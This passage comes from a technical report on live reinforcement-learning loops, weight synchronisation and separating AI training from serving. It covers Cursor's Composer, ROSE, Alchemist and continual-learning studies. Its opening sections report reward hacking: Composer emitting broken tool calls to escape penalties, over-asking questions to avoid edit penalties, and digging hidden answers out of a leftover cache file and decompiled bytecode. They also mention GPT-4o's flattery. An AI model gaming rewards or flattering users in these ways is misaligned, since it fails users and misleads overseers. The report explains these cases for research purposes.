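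The first involved tool calls, the structured requests with which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so a broken call could never receive a negative reward. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but the way training changes probabilities explains it without any intention. Penalties for failed attempts at hard tasks made genuine attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the broken calls, which were never penalized, became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

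In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a response that asked a clarifying question contained no edit to penalise. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wanted some of this, because a model should ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer made edits, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

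Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely, because the model can exploit any weakness in a long chain of software, from data collection to the reward. They also argue that it makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get something done will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

Cursor's own simulations lend this some support. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. There was no user to object, and Cursor relied on monitoring tools to find the behaviour.

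But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state, and in both of their cases the reward did not. The GPT-4o episode is a stronger counterexample, because users' approval probably made the flattery worse. Programmers can spot a bad answer more easily than most people, since broken code tends to fail visibly. A company that trained a general chatbot in a five-hour loop would have a less reliable check, and an attacker could also pose as ordinary users to try to steer the rewards.

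To repair the failure in each case, engineers had to understand a change in the model's behaviour and then alter the training system. If the loop ran inside an isolated site, some of those engineers would have to work there for as long as it ran.

### How much the loop can teach

Live training could not have produced Composer by itself, because it has to start from a model that is already good. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, and if they don't use it, they give no feedback.

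Learning from live users is also inefficient. In a simulation, the developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. A real user makes a request once and gets one rollout, so it is much harder to tell which choices helped. Mistakes in live training also affect customers, rather than just wasting some computing time as they would in a simulation. And because Cursor keeps the live data fully on-policy, Cassano says, its training chips sit idle for long periods while new data comes in. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage the "cherry on top".

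Most of Composer's ability came from sources other than its users' interactions. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two further phases of training: continued pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, then large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor has not said that Composer 1.5, the version in the A/B test, has the same base.

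Composer's last training stage was probably one of the smaller contributors to the model's value, which complicates the case for guarding the last stage on the grounds that it is the most valuable. A developer with a similar recipe would have more reason to protect the large reinforcement learning run that comes before the loop.

Composer's weights were also a less valuable target for thieves than those of a frontier model built in secret, because anyone can download the Kimi base. Cursor could therefore distribute new checkpoints many times a day without much worry about espionage. Its experience shows that a company can run such a loop in a popular commercial product, but it is weaker evidence that a laboratory with the most dangerous model in the world would want to.

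Training cycles are not getting steadily shorter. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often, which would make feedback rarer but more informative. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle for now but would have to lengthen it as tasks got longer. If an agent works for two days before anyone judges the result, a five-hour cycle can't use that judgement on-policy.

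### Permission to train is not a live loop

The large AI labs have permission to train on many of their users' conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who left a setting switched on. It also extended how long it keeps those users' data from 30 days to five years. The change did not cover business customers or developers who use the API. OpenAI and Google had similar consumer policies in 2025. OpenAI could train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, but not by default on data from business plans or its API. Google could use Gemini app conversations to improve its models, subject to the user's activity settings.

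Such terms establish only which data a company may use. They don't show when or whether the company uses it, so they aren't evidence that chatbots learn from conversations as they happen. Anthropic's five-year period is more consistent with storing data for future models than with learning continuously from live conversations. A four-year-old conversation is nearly useless for on-policy training because it came from a model that nobody is training any more. It can still serve as an example for a new model to imitate or as test material.

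There is evidence that companies use interactions in this slower way. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a newsletter issue on the July 2026 models, which came out as a dated release, lists data from OpenAI's users among their training material, along with web pages, licensed data and work by human trainers. According to *Model Drop*, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with code and software tools, supplied by Cursor. Even at that scale, training on user data doesn't require the model to be in public use while it trains.

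Feedback can also influence a model without becoming training data. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026), who works on model behaviour at Cursor, described how the company sorts users' ratings and comments to find a model's weaknesses, then writes harder tests and training tasks that target those weaknesses in a later version. A/B tests between checkpoints serve the same purpose.

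A developer could do all of this in an isolated final stage by collecting and cleaning the conversations beforehand, bringing them in once, and sealing the site until the run ended. Training on user data therefore seriously weakens the isolation argument only when it happens live, which is rare.

There is little evidence of live training outside Cursor. Aigazine, a small news site, reported in early 2026 that Grok 4.20 had a weekly cycle of deployment, data collection, learning and validation, with A/B tests before each release. The report doesn't establish that the learning step changed the model's weights, and a weekly change of instructions or settings would fit the same description. If the weights did change, a leading laboratory was making rolling updates, about a thirtieth as often as Composer gets them.

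### Cursor in late 2026

Cursor has changed a lot since it described the five-hour cycle. In July 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. On August 14, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had finished acquiring it. By early November, the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. At the end of that month, Cursor became Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

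The latest public account of the loop in operation seems to be the podcast from spring 2026, in which Cassano said that Cursor was shipping a new version "every few hours". Later descriptions of training do not mention the loop. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, describes a supplemental training run, fine-tuning on examples generated with Grok 4.5, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介* ("Introducing Grok 4.7") describes a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours and so are poorly suited to a five-hour cycle.

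This silence is only weak evidence that Cursor has stopped. Launch announcements explain how a company made the version it is launching, and a live loop starts after launch. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* summarised training as two phases, without the loop, in the same month that Cursor was describing its five-hour updates. Cursor may have carried the loop over to Grok, kept it only for Tab, or dropped it when Composer disappeared from the menu. The public record supports only the claim that Cursor updated first one and then two widely used models in this way from September 2025 to the spring of 2026.

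## Do training and serving still run on separate machines?

Training and serving still mostly run on separate machines, if "training" means adjusting a model's weights and "serving" means answering customers. But reinforcement learning also needs machines that generate rollouts, and these hold complete, recent copies of the weights. They may be on a different continent from the trainer, and Cursor borrowed some of them from the machines that serve its customers. The second condition for isolating the final stage is that it has its own machines, so whether a developer meets this condition depends largely on where it runs the rollouts.

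### Separate clusters

Training and serving suit different hardware. Training runs text through the network (the forward pass), measures the error, and then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass). The training chips have to exchange results at every step, so they need very fast connections to one another. Serving needs only the forward pass, which a small group of chips can run, but users expect the answer to start almost at once.

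Many AI organisations run training and serving on separate clusters, according to *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba. Different teams operate the clusters, which may be in different data centres connected by a link that carries 10 to 200 gigabits per second.

Suppose a user corrects a chatbot's answer. In this arrangement the correction takes a slow route into the model:

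1. The server generates the answer, discards its intermediate calculations and saves the text of the conversation.
2. Weeks or months later, staff filter the saved text and copy some of it to the training cluster.
3. The trainer runs the text through the model again, then does the backward pass and changes the weights.
4. The developer freezes a checkpoint, tests it and copies it to the servers.

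A one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 40 seconds to copy at 200 gigabits per second and 13 minutes at 10. Either delay is negligible for a copy made once per release. The isolation argument assumes this arrangement, in which text goes into the training cluster, one file comes out, and the cluster has no other job.

### Reinforcement learning needs servers too

Generating a rollout is the same kind of computation as answering a customer, so developers use the same software for both. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, now has a built-in feature for receiving new weights from a trainer. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) designed this feature for models of a trillion or more weights, as they describe in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*.

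In the simplest schedule, generation and training alternate. The rollout machines generate a batch of attempts, the trainer updates the weights, and the rollout machines load the new weights. Because only one job runs at a time, the same chips can do both. *Relax* (2026), a training system for models that handle several media, offers sharing chips this way as one of its two modes.

Alternating between generating rollouts and training wastes a lot of time, because training can't start until the slowest rollout finishes. Gao and colleagues measured this on two small models learning to act in simulated environments. Generating rollouts took over 70% of the total time, and three quarters of the rollouts finished in the first 30% of the time the batch needed, which left many chips idle after that.

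Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the wait by letting the rollout machines keep generating while the trainer uses whichever attempts have finished. This requires separate groups of chips for rollout and training. *Miles v0.1* (2026), another training system, will not start a fully asynchronous run if the trainer and the rollout software share chips.

The price is that some of the data is stale. If a rollout takes *t_gen* minutes and a training step takes *t_train* minutes, then by the time the rollout is complete, its earliest tokens can be up to

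*g_max* = ⌈*t_gen* / *t_train*⌉

steps behind the trainer, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 30-minute rollout with 10-minute steps gives a lag of three. The formula comes from Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, who also popularised a way to limit the damage. Their rollout machines pause briefly when new weights arrive, load them, and carry on with the same unfinished sentence. The beginning of a rollout may then come from one version of the model and the end from another, but the later tokens are fresh.

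Piché and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 17,000 mathematics problems, using 48 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for rollouts and 80 for training. The model reached the same reward about twice as fast as a version that alternated between the two. The factor of two is approximate because they estimated that version's speed from a smaller set-up. The idea has spread quickly, and the developers of Composer 2 cite the work.

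Trainers also correct for any remaining staleness, using the ratios of new to old probabilities from Tab's example. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a trainer that accepts data at most one step old. The trainer also keeps each ratio between 0.2 and 5 so that a few odd tokens can't dominate an update.

### How Composer 2's weights travelled

Cursor's Composer 2 is the best public example of this at a large scale. In the large simulated run before release, as opposed to the live loop with users, the trainer sent updated weights to the rollout machines after every training step. This is called weight synchronisation, and Dzhulgakov puts the interval at 5 to 15 minutes. At one step every 10 minutes, that is 144 new versions of the model a day.

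The model has about a trillion weights and takes up roughly a terabyte. Sending all of it across an ocean every few minutes would be slow and expensive, so Cursor and Fireworks sent only the changes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* and the engineers' account on Sequoia Capital's podcast together give this sequence:

1. The trainer finishes a step.
2. Each training machine compares its share of the new weights with its previous upload and compresses the difference.
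3. The machines upload these differences in parallel to a shared store on Amazon's cloud, while training continues.
4. Each rollout cluster downloads the differences and applies them to its existing copy. The result matches the trainer's version exactly.
5. The rollout servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to swap in the new weights, then continue, sometimes in the middle of a rollout.
6. Finished rollouts go back to the trainer, which repeats the forward pass on them because its own weights may have changed in the meantime.

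Along with the rollouts, the server also sends the trainer a list of the "experts" it used for each token. Experts are subdivisions of the network, and Composer 2 activates only a few of them per token. Without the list, tiny rounding differences could lead the trainer to choose different experts than the server did, and it would then adjust a part of the network that had played no role in the answer.

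The differences are small because reinforcement learning changes each weight very little at a time. Servers often store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Piché and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, which is roughly how far one step moves a weight. The chance that this changes the rounded value is about 0.000001 / 0.00012, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of the stored weights should stay the same.

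Measurements agree with this fairly well. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* reports that over 98% of bf16 weights were identical from one checkpoint to the next. In its example, a full checkpoint is 1,024 GiB and the average difference between checkpoints is 20.3 GiB. Over 50 steps, sending differences reduced the data transferred by about 94%, which is consistent with sending two full copies and 48 differences. Fireworks sells this service, but *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes large reductions, of 32 to 54 times before compression and up to about 100 times after. Cursor reports a smaller transfer for Composer 2 than in Fireworks' example, "a handful of gigabytes" per step.

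A difference file is useless by itself, but anyone with one full copy of the model and all the later difference files can reconstruct every version from that copy through the latest.

### Where the rollout machines were

All of Composer 2's weight updates ran in one cluster. The rollouts ran on clusters in the United States and Europe, and Fireworks operated the serving software. Cassano remembers four clusters, "very far away from each other", while the technical report describes three GPU regions. The rollout clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer, because everything passed through the shared store.

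Another set of machines ran the simulated programming projects. Each project had its own virtual machine, and Cursor could run hundreds of thousands of them per cluster, spread over four regions. These machines didn't need the weights. They executed the model's commands and returned the results, through a proxy that restricted internet access. Cursor also ran a copy of its production backend for tools that a virtual machine couldn't provide alone, such as semantic search.

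Some of the rollout machines had been serving customers. Cassano said that when few people were using Composer 1.5, Cursor's model at the time, the company "just grabbed some inference GPUs" to speed up the training of its successor. Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2* also lists the reuse of production inference among the run's features. Neither account gives the number of GPUs. Cassano's wording suggests that the GPUs switched jobs rather than doing both at once.

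The answer to the second condition therefore varies across Composer 2's training. The trainer had its own machines, but the rollouts did not always, so a GPU that answered customers in the afternoon might have held an unreleased model that night. After release, Cursor used the same synchronisation method to send the live loop's updates to the servers customers were using.

A developer with a big enough site could keep the whole run in one place. Cassano said Cursor spread out its rollouts mainly because very large clusters are hard to find on the market, and he contrasted Cursor's tens of thousands of GPUs with the millions at the big laboratories. In the usual layout that Gao and colleagues describe, the rollout cluster is next to the training cluster, on the same fast network.

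### Rollouts and customers on the same chip

Switching a GPU between serving customers and generating rollouts can be too slow to keep up with demand. Gao and colleagues found that reloading a model takes tens of seconds, while customer demand can jump within one second. Their system, ROSE, avoids the switch by keeping both the model customers use and the model in training in each serving GPU's memory. Customer requests take priority, and rollouts use the remaining capacity.

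In tests with up to 64 serving GPUs and 48 training GPUs, ROSE completed training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems with a fixed set of GPUs, while keeping customers' waiting times within its limits. Weight updates reached the serving cluster within 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit link. The tests used small models, with 8 and 32 billion weights. The paper doesn't report that Alibaba uses ROSE for its own products.

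Their case rests on idle capacity. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight GPUs and found that the chips used only 18.9% of their computing power on average. That figure depends on how many GPUs the experimenters gave the small model, so it is weak evidence about a frontier laboratory that is short of chips. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial coding service run by the software company Nutanix had a measured average load of about 60% of capacity, which may be more typical.

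An air gap around training would have to enclose ROSE's serving GPUs, because they hold the weights of the model being trained. However, they run only the forward pass, while the backward pass still runs elsewhere.

### Serving and training on one machine

A few research systems also run the backward pass on the serving machine. Nearly all of them train only an adapter, mostly to save memory. Training a full model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with two or fewer for serving, because the trainer has to store several other numbers for each weight.

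The usual type of adapter is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

*W*_eff = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, *W* has 16.8 million weights, and with *r* = 8 the adapter adds about 66,000, or 0.4%.

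*FlexLLM* (Miao, Oliaro and colleagues, 2024) runs serving and fine-tuning on the same chips, because the two jobs strain different parts of a chip. When a server generates text one token at a time, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity free. Fine-tuning processes thousands of tokens together and needs mostly arithmetic. But in the first version of the paper, a fine-tuning step took 1,500 milliseconds and a serving step took 50, so a customer whose request had to wait for a fine-tuning step would notice the delay. FlexLLM therefore cuts the fine-tuning work into pieces of a few tokens and fits as many into each serving step as the time limit allows.

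The published version of *FlexLLM* (Oliaro, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.9 to 4.8 times as much fine-tuning under heavy customer load as the systems it was compared with, on models of 8 to 32 billion weights. Even at peak demand, fine-tuning ran at over 76% of its maximum speed. DeltaServe, an add-on to existing serving software, has the same aim. On the Nutanix traffic, it did 39% more fine-tuning than a set-up with a separate GPU for training and met all its response-time targets.

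Both systems can fine-tune on any data, including data unrelated to the customers on the same chip. *Alchemist* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead learns from the conversations that the machine has just served. Its starting point is that a separate trainer repeats work. The backward pass needs the activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the server calculated when it processed the user's message but then threw away. Recalculating them took 30% of training time with one training method and 43% with another.

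With Alchemist, the data path never leaves the machine:

1. A user's message arrives, and the server keeps the activations from reading it.
2. The server generates the answer without keeping further activations, because recording them would slow each token by up to 35%.
3. When the machine has no requests to answer, it does the backward pass with the stored activations and updates the adapter.
4. If a new request arrives, training stops at the next layer until the server has answered. If memory runs short, the system deletes stored activations.

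Training ran up to 1.72 times as fast as with a separate trainer. This is close to the expected maximum, since removing 43% of the work gives a speed-up of 1 / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 1.75. The time per token rose by at most 3%.

However, Huang and colleagues used a single GPU, stored the activations of only one request at a time, and counted only the moments when no customer was waiting. They raised the request rate until no such moments remained, at which point training stops. They also used random data in place of users' preferred answers, so the experiment measured speed but did not test whether the model learned anything.

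*CoLLM* trains a second "shadow" copy of the adapter and then switches the server over to it, so that the adapter doesn't change while it is answering a request. It's meant for many small sites that learn together without pooling their data, and it reportedly does up to three times as much useful work as competing systems.

### One user, six questions

*Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026) is the most careful comparison of the two designs, but also one of the smallest. It examines the overhead of updating an adapter on the server straight after an answer, compared with sending the text to a separate trainer.

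Derehag used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and an adapter with about 1.1 million. The six interactions came from SQuAD, a public set of reading-comprehension questions. Each had a passage of around 4,000 characters, a question and a recorded answer, whose length he set to 16 tokens in one test and 64 in another. He rented two servers, each with one A10G, a mid-range GPU.

In the offline version, one server answered each question and sent the text to a second server. The second server saved the text, read it back, repeated the forward pass, did the backward pass, saved a checkpoint and returned the new adapter. In the online version, a single server kept all the activations from the question and the answer, and updated its adapter in place. Both versions finished each update before taking the next question.

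| Total for six interactions | Offline, 16 tokens | Online, 16 tokens | Offline, 64 tokens | Online, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering (seconds) | 7.90 | 8.37 | 30.07 | 32.31 |
| Repeating the forward pass | 8.23 | none | 34.07 | none |
| Backward pass and update | 11.78 | 11.17 | 48.38 | 44.94 |
| Saving, reading and transfer | 1.36 | under 0.01 | 1.90 | under 0.01 |
| Total elapsed time | 29.26 | 19.54 | 114.43 | 77.25 |
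| Peak memory on the serving machine (GiB) | 3.03 | 7.89 | 3.04 | 16.06 |

Updating on the server cut the elapsed time by 33.2% for the short answers and 32.5% for the long ones. The two versions produced bit-identical adapters after all twelve updates that Derehag checked, so the online version didn't save time by doing a rougher calculation. Nearly all the saving came from not repeating the forward pass. Sending files between the machines took under a second in total.

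Training while serving raised peak memory use on the serving machine from 3.04 to 16.06 GiB with 64-token answers. The offline trainer used about as much (16.11 GiB), but on another machine and after the user had the answer.

Derehag acknowledges important limits in the design. His offline trainer repeated the forward pass one token at a time, exactly as the server had, which made it possible to check that the results matched. A normal trainer already has the whole answer and can process all of its tokens together, which is much faster. If the repeated pass had taken no time, the offline total for long answers would have been about 80 seconds, and the advantage of updating on the server would have shrunk from 32.5% to 4%. A normal trainer would probably also do the backward pass faster, and might then be faster overall than updating on the server.

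The experiment also had only one user, with no other requests waiting. Commercial servers keep costs down by answering many people at once, and every request in progress needs memory. Each 64-token answer in the online version used an extra 13 GiB, so an A10G, which has 24 GB, couldn't have held the activations for two. Going from 16 to 64 tokens added 8.2 GiB, or about 0.17 GiB per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer would need around 90 GiB, even though the model is small enough to run on a phone. A better implementation could reduce this a lot, but the experiment didn't measure how many fewer users a server could handle while learning from one of them.

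The comparison of machine time also overstates the online version's advantage. The offline test reserved two servers and used 229 GPU-seconds, against 77 online, but each server spent much of the test waiting for the other. A trainer shared between many users would have done other work during that time.

Finally, the correct answer was available immediately. Real users may respond an hour later, after the server has deleted the activations, or they may rewrite the answer, in which case the stored activations are from the original draft. Either way, some or all of the forward pass has to be repeated.

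### Is merging worth it?

The systems above use idle chips, reduce repeated calculation and provide fresher data. A developer of a large model can get most of these benefits while keeping the backward pass on separate machines.

Idle serving chips can generate rollouts, as Cursor's did. This is simpler than training on them because a serving machine already has the software and memory needed to generate rollouts. Keeping the data fresh requires fast weight synchronisation, and Cursor updated a live model every few hours with a separate trainer.

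Reusing the server's stored activations to avoid repeating the forward pass does require training and serving on the same machine, but it is suitable only under narrow conditions. The activations are exact only if the weights haven't changed since the server produced them. In asynchronous training the weights usually have changed, so Composer's trainer repeats the forward pass. A service that gives each user a separate adapter and updates it after each conversation fits the conditions much better than a lab training one model for everybody.

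The reasons to keep training and serving on separate machines get stronger at larger scale. A large trainer needs thousands of tightly connected chips, but Dzhulgakov points out that rollouts can run on small groups of chips of different types and ages. Separation also keeps a fault in one system from spreading to the other. During the Composer 2 run, the training job survived many partial or complete outages of the rollout and environment services. If training and serving shared machines, a training fault could interrupt service to customers, and a surge in customer demand would halt training.

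Testing is also difficult if a server updates its own adapter between requests. Cursor tested each live checkpoint before users got it, but here there is hardly time for that. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the training data and limiting how far the model can drift. These measures reduce the risk of a bad update but don't verify that a particular update is good.

Machines that both train and serve models therefore seem most likely to spread among companies with few GPUs and many small adapters, the market that Chen and colleagues have in mind. Those companies usually build on a model that somebody else has finished training. If that model's weights are secret, they need protection on every server that runs it, whether or not the server also trains adapters. Training adapters there adds little to what a thief could take.

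### What frontier laboratories do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published where their rollouts run, how often they synchronise weights, or whether the same chips also serve customers, so the direct evidence comes from other sources. Cursor has described Composer 2 in detail. Gao and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, describe separate clusters as the industry's normal practice. Oliaro and colleagues write that current serving systems keep inference and fine-tuning on separate GPU clusters. Three reports from smaller developers, *Motif 3*, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *INTELLECT-3* (2025), describe a trainer that sends weights to a separate pool of rollout machines during the run.

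We can reasonably infer that the leading laboratories do something similar, because they also train agents on long tasks and face the same problem of slow rollouts, and the asynchronous solution is public and effective. It's much less certain that they lend machines that serve customers to training. They have the same reason to, since their demand also falls at night, but their models are more secret and they have more to lose. There is no public evidence that any of them runs the backward pass for a frontier model on machines that are serving customers. One of FlexLLM's authors lists an affiliation with Anthropic and another with Mistral, but that doesn't show that either company uses the system.

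If the inference is right, a leading laboratory could still give its final stage its own machines, but these would have to include the rollout fleet. Cassano estimates that with very efficient software, rollouts need a third as many GPUs as the trainer. Dzhulgakov gives the conventional split as one third of the cluster for training and two thirds for rollouts. So if the trainer needs 20,000 GPUs, the isolated site needs about 27,000 to 60,000, plus the ordinary computers that run the simulated tasks. During the run, the laboratory couldn't borrow idle chips that normally serve customers without bringing them inside the isolated site's boundary.

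## Could deployed models learn continuously?

Researchers have built small models that keep learning after deployment. But as of December 2026, no frontier AI company has publicly described a product whose weights change in response to live use. Chatbots that seem to get to know their users do so by storing notes, without any change to the model's weights.

Continual learning means that a deployed system improves from new experience and keeps the improvement, by any method. A chatbot already adapts within a conversation because it can read everything the user has typed so far, but it loses that adaptation when the conversation ends. To make the improvement last, the developer has to store it somewhere, and where they store it largely determines whether the final training stage still ends and still runs on its own machines. In the table, "writable weights" means weights that training software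 on that machine can change.

| Where the developer stores the change | Who benefits | Machines that need writable weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | Everyone | The trainer (servers just load each new copy) |
| A shared adapter | Everyone | The trainer, which changes only the adapter but must read the whole model |
| A private adapter or memory module | One user or organisation | A trainer, or the serving machine if the change happens during a conversation |
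| Text notes | Anyone whose model can search the notes | None after release |

### Why new learning damages old abilities

The main technical obstacle to changing weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*.

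Training on a new example can change a model's answers to old ones, even when the model has only two weights. Suppose a model calculates *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and has learned weights of 1 and 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It then trains on a new example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight has no effect on this example, so training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 for the old input instead of 2.

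Weights of 3 and −1 would have produced both answers. The model could therefore have learned the new answer and kept the old one, but training didn't find those weights because nothing in the new data penalised losing the old answer. In a large model, each weight contributes to a huge number of abilities, and no one can list them all to check which ones new training has damaged.

The oldest remedy is to mix some of the earlier training data with the new. This works fairly well for an ordinary update, where the developer has weeks to prepare the mixture and test the result. Transformer overstates what an update requires when it describes one as retraining on everything the model already knew, since DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp by continuing from a checkpoint of its previous release. But mixing in old data is awkward for a model meant to learn from each conversation as it happens.

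Other remedies limit how much training can change the model. The developer can freeze the main weights and train an adapter, penalise changes in the model's behaviour, or train on the model's own responses instead of responses from another source. Removing an adapter restores the original model, so the forgetting is reversible, but the model can still perform worse while the adapter is in use.

Experts disagree about how serious catastrophic forgetting is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-founded a company to build continually learning agents, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Lampinen (2026) argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field spent years on the wrong problems. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

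### Training everyone's model on its own experience

Cursor's five-hour cycle changed the weights shared by all its users and depended on turning their reactions into numerical rewards. Often there is no obvious reward. A customer's software may return an error message or a description of what happened, and the developer can't rerun the task in the customer's systems to try something else.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, propose a way to train on such text directly. Their method, from Microsoft Research, runs in a loop:

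1. The deployed model works on tasks, and the developer collects records of what it did and what text came back.
2. The model reads the records one after another and writes a growing list of general lessons.
3. The developer makes two copies of the model. One, the teacher, stays frozen and has the lessons in its prompt. The other, the student, trains without seeing them.
4. The student reads part of a recorded interaction and writes the next response. The training software compares the two copies' probabilities for every token in that response and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer to the teacher's.
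5. The developer deploys the student and starts collecting records again.

If the training works, the student behaves as if it had the lessons in front of it. At each token, the software tries to reduce

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) · log( *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*) ),

where *p*(*y*) is the student's probability for a possible next token *y*, *q*(*y*) is the teacher's, and the sum covers all the possible tokens (in practice, the 256 that the student considers likeliest). Suppose the model has to choose between moving down, into a hole, and moving right. The student gives each move 50%, while the teacher, which has read a lesson about holes, gives them 10% and 90%. Then *D* is about 0.51. If training shifts the student to 20% and 80%, *D* falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two agree.

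Dong and colleagues tested this on two text games. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a grid of nine squares, two of which are holes, and in Sokoban it pushes a box onto a target. They removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to work out what the symbols on the map meant. Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games, and the test used 128 new maps. The results below are for a model with 1.7 billion weights on Frozen Lake and one with 4 billion on Sokoban.

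| Share of games won | Frozen Lake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Lessons in the prompt | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Lessons trained into the weights | 31.1% | 21.4% |

The models learned from experience, but having the lessons in the prompt produced about 70% of the total gain in Frozen Lake and 77% in Sokoban. Changing the weights produced the rest. The quality of the lessons also mattered a lot. When Dong and colleagues replaced the lessons with raw records of Sokoban games, the trained model won 7.8% of its games, hardly better than with no experience. The small Frozen Lake model gained more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, possibly because the larger model's lessons described strategies the small one couldn't carry out.

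The Frozen Lake model forgot little over two rounds. Its score on a separate test of following instructions stayed close to where it started, while a comparison model trained on the teacher's responses got clearly worse. This supports training a model on its own responses, but the comparison covers only 40 training steps and one test of old abilities. A frontier model that learned this way for a year would go through many more rounds and have far more abilities it could forget. The games are also very simple, and the trained model in the table still lost more than two thirds of them on a nine-square grid.

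In this design, only the trainer needs to be able to change the weights, and it never needs access to users' systems, so a developer could run it at an isolated site. But each training round depends on records from the model that the previous round produced. The developer therefore has to deploy the weights between rounds, and the process has no final round.

### Adapters for everyone

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that freezes the main model and stores what it learns from users in two small adapters. The method is designed for messages that contain several requests, not all of which should become habits. In the paper's example, a user corrects a factual error, points out that the answer broke a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests an unrelated poem.

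The method splits the message into separate comments and compares each with the original task. Let *V* be the set of answers that fully satisfy the task, and *V_c* the subset that also satisfy comment *c*.

- If *V_c* = *V*, every good answer has to satisfy the comment. The factual correction and the length limit are of this type, which Li and colleagues call Fix.
- If *V_c* contains only some of the answers in *V*, the comment expresses a preference among good answers, like the kitchen analogy. They call this Spec.
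- If the comment is unclear, contradicts the task or starts a new one, like the poem, they call it Null and don't train on it.

One adapter, the generalist, learns from the Fix comments. As in the Microsoft method, a frozen copy of the model receives the comments, and the adapter learns to match that copy's behaviour without them. An extra penalty discourages changes to the original model's behaviour on everything else. The second adapter, the specialist, takes the generalist's answer and either keeps it or requests a particular revision.

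Li and colleagues tested two models on new requests from MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users. The average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. In a smaller test of repeated learning, they trained on one half of the tasks, deployed the model on the other half, and trained again on the new feedback. The score improved both times.

Feedback from real users helped less than feedback from simulated users. After training on 15,000 real conversations, Ministral gained about 3.8 points on a test of following instructions, but its win rate against the responses in the original conversations rose by only about 1 point. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones. More than a third of the comments in the real conversations were labeled Null. Results from simulated users may therefore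 make learning during deployment look easier than it is.

The experiments also show that a model can easily learn a preference too broadly. When Li and colleagues trained the specialist without examples of answers to leave alone, Ministral's score on the instruction test fell from 69.7 to 57.6, about 8 points below the untrained model. The full method caused little apparent forgetting, and Ministral's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.11 points.

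Adapters make it easier in one respect to isolate a final training stage, because the main model has a last training step. But the machines that train the adapters are still sensitive. They have to run text through the full model to work out how the adapter should change, so anyone who broke into one of them would find a complete copy of the weights.

### Adapters for one customer

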